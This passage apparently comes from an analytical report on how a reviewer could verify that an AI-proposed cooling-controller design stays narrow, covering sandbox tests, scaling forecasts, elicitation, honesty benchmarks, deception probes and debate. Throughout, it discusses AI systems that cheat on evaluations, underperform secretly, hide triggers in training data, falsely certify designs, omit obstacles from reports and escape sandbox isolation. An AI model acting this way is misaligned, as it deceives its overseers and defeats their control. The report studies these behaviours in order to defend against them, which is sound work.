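In the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of the levels. This score depends on the trained model's architecture, its training data, the reinforcement learning that followed, the harness and the computing spent on each game, so it doesn't show that every system with a similar architecture learns very well. The same network with random weights would presumably make no progress in the games.

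Training aimed at this kind of game may explain part of the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even carefully built benchmarks lose value as companies expand their training data to target them, as happened to its predecessors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that Anthropic had not explained the gain behind Claude Opus 5's record, and suggested targeted data labeling and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. A model trained on thousands of similar games may need few actions in a new one because it has already learned what such games tend to be like. Kirsch and colleagues would call part of this advantage "task identification."

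Knowledge can also come from earlier attempts. *ARC-AGI-Arcade*, the software company Agno's leaderboard for the 25 public games, separates "cold" runs from "warm" and "seeded" ones, which start with knowledge from previous runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.15 percent in a cold run and 100 percent in two of three warm ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 88.78 and 96.42 percent after it received knowledge from GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. Those two scores are weak evidence of how fast Gemini 3.7 Flash learns, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already done much of the exploring. A learning test has to start cold, preferably on unpublished tasks. An entrant in one of ARC Prize's contests remarked that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the hidden ones.

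The offline competition is closer to a prototype test. Each entry runs on one graphics processor for at most nine hours, without a network connection, on games its makers have never seen. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 under these conditions and warns against comparing it with scores from the public games with unlimited computing.

To find out what a design contributes, a researcher would have to hold the other ingredients fixed. One experiment would train two designs on the same data with the same amount of compute, then compare their learning curves in the same harness. Another would train one design on several datasets and test whether it learns broadly after all of them or only some. Outsiders can't run either experiment on Astra, but both are feasible with a prototype the size of design C.

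Design C would score zero on ARC-AGI-3, but that score would not help the reviewer judge whether the design is narrow, because its log is too small for the games. One screen has 4,096 cells, which would fill 342 entries at one cell per reading and twelve readings per entry. The log holds 1,000 entries, so it could not fit even three full screens. The reviewer could instead build much smaller games, with a dozen numbers for a screen and a few pump settings for moves. ARC Prize also concedes that its games all have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Even if a prototype failed to learn many such games, it would have failed at only one kind of task.

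### What 60 flat curves would show

Suppose the prototype shows no learning in any of 60 held-out domains. Let p be the share of all domains of this kind that it can learn. If the reviewer drew the 60 independently and at random, the chance of picking none that it can learn is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The 95 percent upper bound on the share of domains the prototype could learn is therefore about 5 percent. If the true share were higher, the chance of seeing no learning in any tested domain would be less than one in twenty.

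Even with this guarantee, the prototype could still be able to learn almost 500 domains on a list of 10,000. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes 299 flat curves, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes 2,995. The calculation also assumes that the test always detects learning. If it detects learning only four times in five, perhaps because the examples ran out too early, the bound for 60 domains rises from 4.9 to 6.1 percent. And it assumes that the prototype behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it.

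Domains can easily fail to be independent. Sixty scramblings of the same handwritten digits are closer to one domain than to 60. If the 60 domains come from ten families, and a system that can learn one member of a family can learn them all, then there are only ten independent draws and the bound is 26 percent. Extra seeds do not add draws either. Six domains with ten seeds each give 60 flat curves but only six independent draws, so the bound is 39 percent.

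Testing more domains also makes false alarms more likely. If each test has a one-in-twenty chance of showing learning where there is none, 60 tests will produce about three false alarms on average, with a 95 percent chance of at least one. The reviewer should therefore repeat any positive result with fresh data before rejecting a design. If the result holds up, the upper bound no longer matters much, because the prototype has learned something outside its job and the reviewer needs to find out what else it can learn.

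The reviewer draws the test domains at random from a list, and the bound applies only to domains on that list. If every domain on it is a series of sensor readings, 60 flat curves don't show whether the prototype can learn from text. The list should be long, and the reviewer should draw from it only after the engineers have handed over the prototype, so that neither they nor the proposing system can prepare for particular domains.

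The bound also gives every domain equal weight. Finding weaknesses in computer networks might be one domain among thousands, so a random draw would almost certainly miss it, and a prototype could learn it and still be well within the 5 percent. The reviewer should choose important domains like this one and test them in addition to the 60. Their results do not count toward the bound because they were not drawn at random.

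## What a passed sandbox test leaves open

Suppose a prototype of design C with 2.5 million weights, a quarter of the full number, shows no learning in any of the 60 held-out domains, and the company now wants to train the full controller. The larger network might still learn things the smaller one could not. The testers might have missed an ability the prototype had, or the prototype might have behaved differently because it was being tested. The engineers also had to build a working version of the design under review to run the test.

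### Predicting a large network from a small one

AI companies already predict large models from small ones, because a failed full-size training run is very expensive. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with language models of up to 17 billion weights. For multiple-choice tests, they rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. They then fit the rule

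−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the accuracy, C is the computing used in training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For example, suppose four times the computing raises Q from 0.20 to 0.40. Then −log Q falls from 1.61 to 0.92, a factor of 0.57. The rule predicts that another fourfold increase will raise Q to about 0.59, and a third to about 0.74.

The team fitted the rule to smaller models and used it to predict the performance of models that used up to 6.7 times as much computing. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the worst was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. Other methods do about as well. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, report an average error of 1.55 percent on eight benchmarks for a model with 70 billion weights. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural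 network that makes the forecasts, with an average error of 1.99 percent on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard type of curve.

These are good results, but they don't help with a prototype that has shown no ability. If it does no better than guessing, Q is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Krajewski and colleagues fit their rule only to runs that beat guessing by at least five points. For the 70-billion-weight forecast, the ByteDance team set aside the questions that small models cannot do, then estimated the score on the whole benchmark from the questions they can. This is reasonable when both groups contain the same types of question. But a prototype's skill at cooling gives no such basis for estimating whether a larger version could learn about proteins.

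Forecasts can also fail for abilities that small models do have. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

### Are the jumps real?

Some abilities seem to be missing from small models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. Researchers disagree about whether these jumps are real or come from how people score the tests.

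*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains how a pass mark can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose a correct answer has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right independently with probability p. It gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.1 percent when p is 0.5, 11 percent when p is 0.8, and 60 percent when p is 0.95. As p rises steadily, a score that counts only perfect answers stays near zero and then climbs quickly. Using a continuous score where possible avoids this problem. The learning-curve test already does so by plotting average error, although noise could still hide a small improvement.

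Some jumps remain even with continuous scores, however, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* proposes that any single training run either learns the skill or doesn't, so the jump is real for that run, but the probability of learning the skill can rise gradually with model size. To test this, the team replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 language models with random weights, then trained each model further with 80 different seeds. One-tenth of the training data came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Runs of the model with 500 million weights split into two clusters, with some scoring near zero because they never learned the answer format, while the model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format consistently. The smaller model's clusters remained when the team measured loss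 instead of accuracy. In the team's addition experiments, some networks could learn the skill at sizes well below those at which most seeds did.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found much the same in Pythia, a family of public language models. They examined five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds each. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, but all ten seeds learned to at both 160 million and 410 million weights. A reviewer who saw one small model fail and concluded that larger ones would fail too would have been wrong about every model at those two sizes.

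A prototype may also look narrow because its engineers tuned it badly. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small language models are much more sensitive than large ones to hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before training. Only 7.9 percent of randomly chosen configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss in a model with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1 percent in one with 134 million. If engineers try four random configurations on the smaller model, there is a 72 percent chance that none comes that close, and with 16 the chance is still 27 percent. The team could see no scaling law with four configurations per size and needed 256 for an accurate one. The reviewer should therefore ask how many configurations the engineers tried. Trying many is practical at this size, since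 a model with 4 million weights trains in under an hour on one graphics processor.

There may be earlier signs inside the network. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed and watched for an attention head that attends to the previous symbol. A network needs this head before it can form an induction head. It typically appeared 975 steps before the induction ability did, or about 15 percent of the run, and the runs that formed it first were nearly always the first to gain the ability. The models' early behavior did not predict the timing. But when Howe built an artificial language in which attending to the previous symbol was useful for other reasons, the same sign produced false alarms in all ten runs that could never gain the ability, until Howe required a second sign as well. This is a single-author preprint about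 small models, and the method works only when someone already knows which internal part to watch, which nobody does for a cooling controller that is starting to become a general learner.

### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Even at full size, a system may have an ability that a test doesn't reveal. Drawing out such an ability is called elicitation. For language models, this can mean better instructions, more computation per question, extra tools or some further training.

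*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how much elicitation matters. It gave six language models far more tokens per task than testers usually allow and let them submit up to 999 answers.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
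| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models. Still, the table shows that the gain can be 12 points or almost nothing, so adding a standard number of points can't correct for poor elicitation. Newer models generally scored higher at the large limits, so a fixed limit may understate their abilities more. On a separate set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

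Repeated submissions added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the benchmark. Part of this gain comes from having more chances, since the main analysis counts a run as successful if any of its answers is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated tries added 9.3 points when the model got no feedback and 25.2 points when it was told whether each answer was correct. The higher figure is the relevant one for a reviewer if the installed system would get that kind of feedback, as a cooling controller would from readings of the plant's electricity use.

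A better harness, the software around a model, can make an even larger difference. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger AI systems wrote harnesses for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, without retraining it. Its score rose by an average of 0.275 over 72 runs, and the best harness raised it from 0.489 to 0.912. Some of that gain came from reasoning the stronger system had done in advance and put into the harness. But the reviewer should still count the gain if someone could write such a harness for the installed system. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats its own published figures as reasonable lower bounds for similar reasons.

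Design C has no instructions to improve, but the testers still have to choose how to present each domain. If the readings in training ran from 0 to 100 and the traffic counts run into the thousands, the prototype could fail because of the scale of the numbers. The testers should try several scales and orderings, choose the best combination on one set of data, and report its result on another.

Further training is harder to interpret, because success after retraining would not show that the frozen controller is a general learner. Baherwani and colleagues used a more precise method. They took the attention patterns from a model that had just gained an ability and imposed them on a version saved shortly before. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier version already had nearly everything else it needed. The reviewer can't do this with a prototype that has never shown the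 ability, because there is no later version to copy the patterns from.

### Prototypes that could recognize a test

A language model may also detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run. A model that detects a test could deliberately do badly, and its learning curve would then be flat no matter how much it could learn.

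It is unclear how large a model has to be for this. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covers 15 models with between 270 million and 70 billion weights, and concludes that awareness grows predictably with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) disputes this, partly because the earlier work had only one or two sizes from most model families (Gemma 3, with five, was an exception), and finds no simple rule across the families it covers. But even the smallest of the 15 models is 27 times the size of design C, and all were trained on text.

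A controller with random weights can't recognize a test. A small network trained only on cooling logs almost certainly can't either, because its training data contain nothing about reviewers or what happens to systems that fail. It may behave differently in the sandbox, but only because the data are different. The risk that a system will recognize the test becomes serious when a design contains or calls a language model, as in the version of design A that sends its log to an outside model, or when a controller uses one to rewrite its own code. For such designs, the test should look as much like ordinary use as possible.

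A very simple program can also behave differently in a test if its code contains a rule for doing so. The proposing system could have written a line that keeps the learner off unless the controller is connected to a real building. The reviewer should therefore look for any code that checks the date, the network or the name of the machine, and find out why a cooling controller needs it.

Some models cheat on tests, which affects their results. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness, for example by finding hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

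| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors based partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

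Cheating usually raises a score, so it wouldn't explain a flat learning curve. But if the reviewer counts every cheating attempt as a failure, a system that cheats on many tasks could look less able to learn than it is. It would be better to mark those results as unknown and repair the test. METR also observed that the model reasoned about the evaluation, and warned that a future model with less visible misbehavior might only have learned to hide it.

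### Building something in order to test it

A test can also do harm. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that they reached parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No one had directed them to do this. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the models' behavior during six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, all in separate sandboxes.

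The evaluations were meant to find out what the models could do, so they ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Good elicitation therefore conflicts with containment, because more tools, more computing power and fewer restrictions make a test both more informative and more dangerous.

OpenAI has since begun to isolate its sandboxes more strictly and has added limits on internet access. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After an alert of the highest severity, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it assessed smaller ones.

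The time limit addresses a problem that better sandboxes would not have solved. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. OpenAI says one of its teams had seen some of the activity, but the leaders who handled a later security incident did not know how significant that activity was.

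A prototype of design C is far less dangerous than these agents because it can't write code or use tools, and it outputs only a few numbers. But it is also easy to isolate. The engineers can run it on a machine that has no network connection and shares no services with other prototypes, then carry the results out as a file of numbers. If the design needs an outside language model, the sandbox has to be strong enough to contain that model, however small the rest of the controller is.

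### Growing the design in steps

A small prototype is easier to contain, but predicting how the full system will behave requires a large one. A reasonable compromise is to scale up the prototype in steps and stop if something unexpected happens.

For design C, the engineers could train networks with about 156,000, 625,000, 2.5 million and 10 million weights. Each increase in size quadruples the computing, which is within the 6.7-fold range that Krajewski and colleagues tested. Only the size of the network should change, so every prototype should train on all 20,000 plants, with the full log and for the full number of steps.

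At each size:

1. The engineers write down how well they expect the prototype to cool a new plant, with a margin of error. The reviewer names one person who can stop the work and another who must approve any restart.
2. The engineers tune the prototype, train it with many seeds and save copies throughout training.
3. The testers run the learning-curve test on the saved copies as well as the final ones, with several ways of presenting each domain.
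4. Work stops if any copy learns in a held-out domain and the result holds up on fresh data. It also stops if the cooling results fall outside the predicted margin, because the engineers then don't understand how the design scales. An attempt to reach anything outside the sandbox stops it immediately, as does an alert that nobody can explain within 30 minutes.
5. If the work stops, the engineers lock away or delete the weights. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the July incident.

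Running the smaller networks takes little computing. One run at each of the first three sizes takes about a third as much as one full-size run. On the processor assumed in the European Commission's example, 14 runs at each of those sizes would take about 12 hours in total.

The last step is to train the full controller in the sandbox, before anyone connects it to a building. This removes the need to predict a larger network's behavior from a smaller one, but by then the company has built the system under review. At 16 bits per weight, the controller fits in a 20-megabyte file that anyone with access could copy. For a more dangerous design, the reviewer might refuse this step and have to rely on a forecast.

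Such a forecast could easily be wrong. Suppose one run in 20 produces a general learner at 2.5 million weights. A test with 14 seeds would find none 49 percent of the time, and at 10 million weights most runs might produce one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a similar point about training time. If an ability can appear after a little more training, tests of copies saved during training offer only limited assurance about the final model.

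The steps would also miss a deliberate trigger. A design could keep a general learner switched off until the controller receives one particular sequence of five 16-bit sensor readings. There are 2⁸⁰ such sequences, so the tests would almost certainly never include the right one, and the design would pass at every size. If the trigger is in the code, the reviewer may find it by reading the code. But if the proposing system hid it in the simulated plants, so that it ended up in the weights after training, the reviewer would have to find those five readings among the logs of 20,000 plants.

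## Asking the proposing system to certify narrowness

If the proposing system hid a trigger in the simulated plants, perhaps no one else knows about it. The easiest way to find out is to ask the system. A reviewer could require a certificate of narrowness with every design, either as a proof or, failing that, in plain words. The proposing system could probably write one in seconds.

A reviewer can rely on the proposing system's certification only if the system knows whether its design is narrow and reports this truthfully. An honest system may certify design C because it wrongly believes the design will only ever learn about cooling plants. Another system may have worked out that design C will learn broadly and certify it anyway so that the design gets built.

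The proposing system can easily tell whether design A is narrow, because A is a fixed table that anyone can read. For design C, it would have to forecast the result of training, and *ArchitectureIQ* showed that even strong models are poor at comparing small architectures they haven't run. Having written the design helps a little, since the system may know why it chose a particular range of plants. But it also has to judge which details matter, and even small ones can. In the scrambled-digit experiments, how often the label order repeated affected when general learning appeared. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding from a biology exercise that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 was "poorly calibrated" about novelty and the relative importance of technical details.

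### How much a bare statement is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of designs are general learners. The proposing system withholds its certificate from 90 percent of those and, out of caution, from 5 percent of narrow designs. Out of 1,000 designs:

| | Certified | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General learners | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Narrow systems | 931 | 49 | 980 |

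A certified design is a general learner with probability 2/933, or about 0.2 percent. For an uncertified design the figure is 18/67, or about 27 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(certificate | general) / P(certificate | narrow) = (2/98) × (0.10/0.95) ≈ 0.002.

If the system certifies everything, the last fraction is 1 and the risk stays at 2 percent. A certificate is therefore informative only if the system withholds it often from general learners and seldom from narrow ones.

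The 90 percent figure depends on both the system's knowledge and its honesty. Suppose the system recognizes a share k of general learners and withholds the certificate from a share h of those it recognizes, but certifies any it mistakes for narrow. It then withholds certificates from k × h of all general learners, or about 90 percent when both shares are 95 percent. A perfectly honest system that recognizes only 40 percent would certify 12 of the 20 general learners, and the risk for a certified design would be 1.3 percent. A system that recognizes all 20 but is honest about only 40 percent of them would produce the same numbers. The reviewer therefore can't tell from the number of certificates whether the system needs more experiments to improve its knowledge or different incentives to make it honest.

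### Statements, arguments and proofs

A certificate can also contain reasons, which reduces how much the reviewer has to take on trust.

| Form | Example | What the reviewer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | Design C will learn only about cooling plants | The system's knowledge and honesty |
| Argument with checkable steps | All the plants share one layout, and networks trained on similar tasks tend to stay specialized | Any step that is too hard to check, and that nothing important is missing |
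| Formal proof | Design B's error on the two-switch task never falls below ¼ | The definition of "narrow" and the proof checker |

A reviewer can check part of the argument in the table by reading the simulator's code to confirm the single layout, and the experiments by Goddard and colleagues to see how specialized networks arise. It is harder to check whether the plants are similar enough for those experiments to apply, because nobody has a measure of similarity for cooling plants. Even if every step is true, the argument could leave out a setting that shuffles the sensors, so the reviewer still has to trust the system not to omit anything relevant.

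A reviewer who receives a formal proof, as in proof-carrying code, doesn't have to rely on the proposing system's honesty, because a sound checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it. This holds only if the reviewer supplies the definition of narrowness. Otherwise the system could define a narrow controller as one that never opens a network connection, then prove that a general learner meets that definition. Nobody can yet write a useful proof for design C, so the reviewer will get statements and arguments instead, and needs to know how honest AI systems are.

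### Separating lies from mistakes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures a language model's honesty separately from its accuracy. Many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy, so a model that knows more facts looks more honest. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then record what the model states when a separate prompt gives it a reason to say something else. If the statement differs from the belief, the model has lied, whether or not the belief is true. The researchers measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth.

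Grok 2 lied in 63.0 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so in early 2025 models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but, if anything, less honest.

Some newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial companion to an Anthropic system card (a company's report on its tests of a model), gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These are one company's models, and MASK had been public for about a year by then, so it's hard to know how much of the gain extends beyond this kind of test.

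*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six kinds of scenario in MASK. In the one most like a design review, the model's instructions contain private facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. A proposing system would similarly have the whole design in its input. But MASK counts only outright falsehoods, and an argument for narrowness may mislead without containing any.

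A reviewer could borrow the method by giving the design to a fresh copy of the proposing system, without revealing who wrote it or what depends on the answer, and asking the copy to predict whether the designed system will learn outside its domain. If the copy predicts broad learning but the original certified the design as narrow, the reviewer has good reason to suspect that the original lied. If both predict narrowness but a prototype then learns protein measurements, it is more likely that the original didn't know. The method fails if the copy guesses that it is taking part in a design review.

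### Training models to confess

The MASK team also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies matched the team's labels in 83.6 percent of cases. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to be similarly honest about its answers. After the main answer, the model writes a report that lists every instruction it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting a violation doesn't reduce that reward.

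In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", but the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

The model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4 percent of the time, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehavior. As described, this is a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. If the model broke instructions in 40 percent of its answers, for instance, it would have failed to confess 11 percent of its violations. OpenAI attributes almost all of these failures to real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed.

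OpenAI also trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool. Its main answers got worse as it learned to exploit the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader scored them. OpenAI's explanation is that admitting a trick is easier than inventing a consistent story to cover it.

This only partly applies to certificates. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare confession to an anonymous tip line, where a model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep the reward for the misdeed. The 4.4 percent figure comes from a setting where the model lost no reward by being honest, whereas in a design review, a system that admits its design is general loses the approval.

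Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained AI agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehave. For GPT-4.1, this reduced undetected successful attacks from 56 to 6 percent. The agents were trained on misbehavior they had been instructed to commit, but they also reported misbehavior that was not instructed. If the training also generalized to writing designs, a proposing system might report a hidden trigger while inserting it.

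### What companies report about newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of how models describe their own work. On coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented what it had done four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, for instance by falsely claiming to have verified something. When the search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. But Astra is harder to monitor, because it is less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when testers pushed it to underperform secretly, it could do so without being detected.

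*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI fixed the tested behaviors one by one without fixing the underlying problem. It cites a fall in attacks on planted targets from 55.4 percent for Sol to zero for Astra, compared with only a two- or threefold gap in realistic work environments. That smaller gap matches the rates when the model has a policy on when to ask for confirmation, which are 8.0 percent for Sol and 3.0 percent for Astra. Without the policy, the rates are 18.8 and 3.4 percent, more than a fivefold gap, so the post uses the comparison that favors its argument. The pattern also fits a real but incomplete improvement about as well as it fits the post's explanation.

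Later models have not improved in every respect. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A reviewer has to worry about such omissions in an argument for narrowness. OpenAI has also disclosed more serious cases. The Swedish news article *Avslöjandet* (Colliander, 2026) describes six from the preceding half year, in which models invented figures, hid mistakes or wrote themselves instructions for getting around restrictions.

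The choice of model to write the design also matters a lot. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the security company Gray Swan's figures for reward hacking, which means pursuing a high score instead of the actual task. The figures range from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### From past conduct to an unbuilt system

Nearly all this evidence concerns facts a model already knew or things it had just done. A certificate contains both forecasts and claims of that kind, such as "I added no code that checks for a sandbox" or "I rejected a narrower design because it used more electricity." Confession training could plausibly make the proposing system's reports about its own work more honest, and a reviewer can check some of them against the code or a log.

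The statement "After training on 20,000 plants, the controller will not learn traffic flow" is a forecast. The log can't be used to verify it, and an honest system can get it wrong. OpenAI found that confessions fail mainly when the model is confused, and anyone forecasting how design C will turn out will usually be confused.

The reviewer could ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, and score it once the engineers have trained some prototypes. One standard score is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability of a general learner and x is 1 if the prototype becomes one and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. If the system's actual estimate is 30 percent, stating 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 0 gives 0.30. This rewards honest reporting as long as nothing else depends on the number. But if a low number also gets the design approved, a difference of 0.09 may be too small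 to deter the system from understating the probability.

### Reading beliefs from internal activity

A reviewer who has access to the proposing system's internals can use them as evidence alongside its statements. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell apart the activations from honest and deceptive answers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

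Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, used linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion weights, but were 70 to 80 percent accurate in models above 7 billion and more than 90 percent accurate in versions trained to reason. The researchers then repeatedly removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe. They found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encode deception, depending on the model.

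*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 for a model with only 1 billion weights. The models and the examples of deception differ between the two papers, so success on one set of lies is poor evidence of success on another. *Pressure-Testing* also checks whether probes still work when the model writes like a pirate or a poet, and retrains them on some of these styles to test whether the training data causes their fragility. *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes recent evidence that models may represent different forms of deception differently, which would make a universal detector harder to build.

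A probe for deception may have nothing consistent to detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easiest case for a probe, in which some feature inside the model switches on whenever the model deceives, but nobody has established that models have such a feature.

To check a certificate, the reviewer would want a probe trained on lies about unbuilt designs. The engineers could generate these lies by instructing the proposing system to describe known designs falsely, though an instructed lie may produce different activations from an unprompted one. The reviewer would also need access to the system's activations, which companies rarely give to customers. And a probe for deception can't catch a false certificate that the system internally represents as true.

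### Adding a critic

A reviewer could instead give the design and its certificate to another AI system and ask it to find flaws. When only the proposing system argues that the design is narrow, the reviewer is relying on what researchers call consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. In a debate, a second adviser argues for the opposite answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debates about COVID-19 improved human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 percent.

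In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, with three turns each of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, but went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with a single adviser. The gain from debate is large, though 57.6 percent is still not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the team combined several people's answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions the debate didn't cover, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

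Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though this drop could be due to chance. If a company automates the whole review, debate may not make its AI judge more accurate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the experiment closest to a design review. A proposer solves a problem and defends its solution, a critic decides for itself whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The score averages the judge's performance on correct solutions with its performance on incorrect ones.

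| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change when a critic joins (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes are within the noise. Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, and accepting a wrong solution is the error a reviewer most wants to avoid. A single critique did about as well as a longer exchange. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

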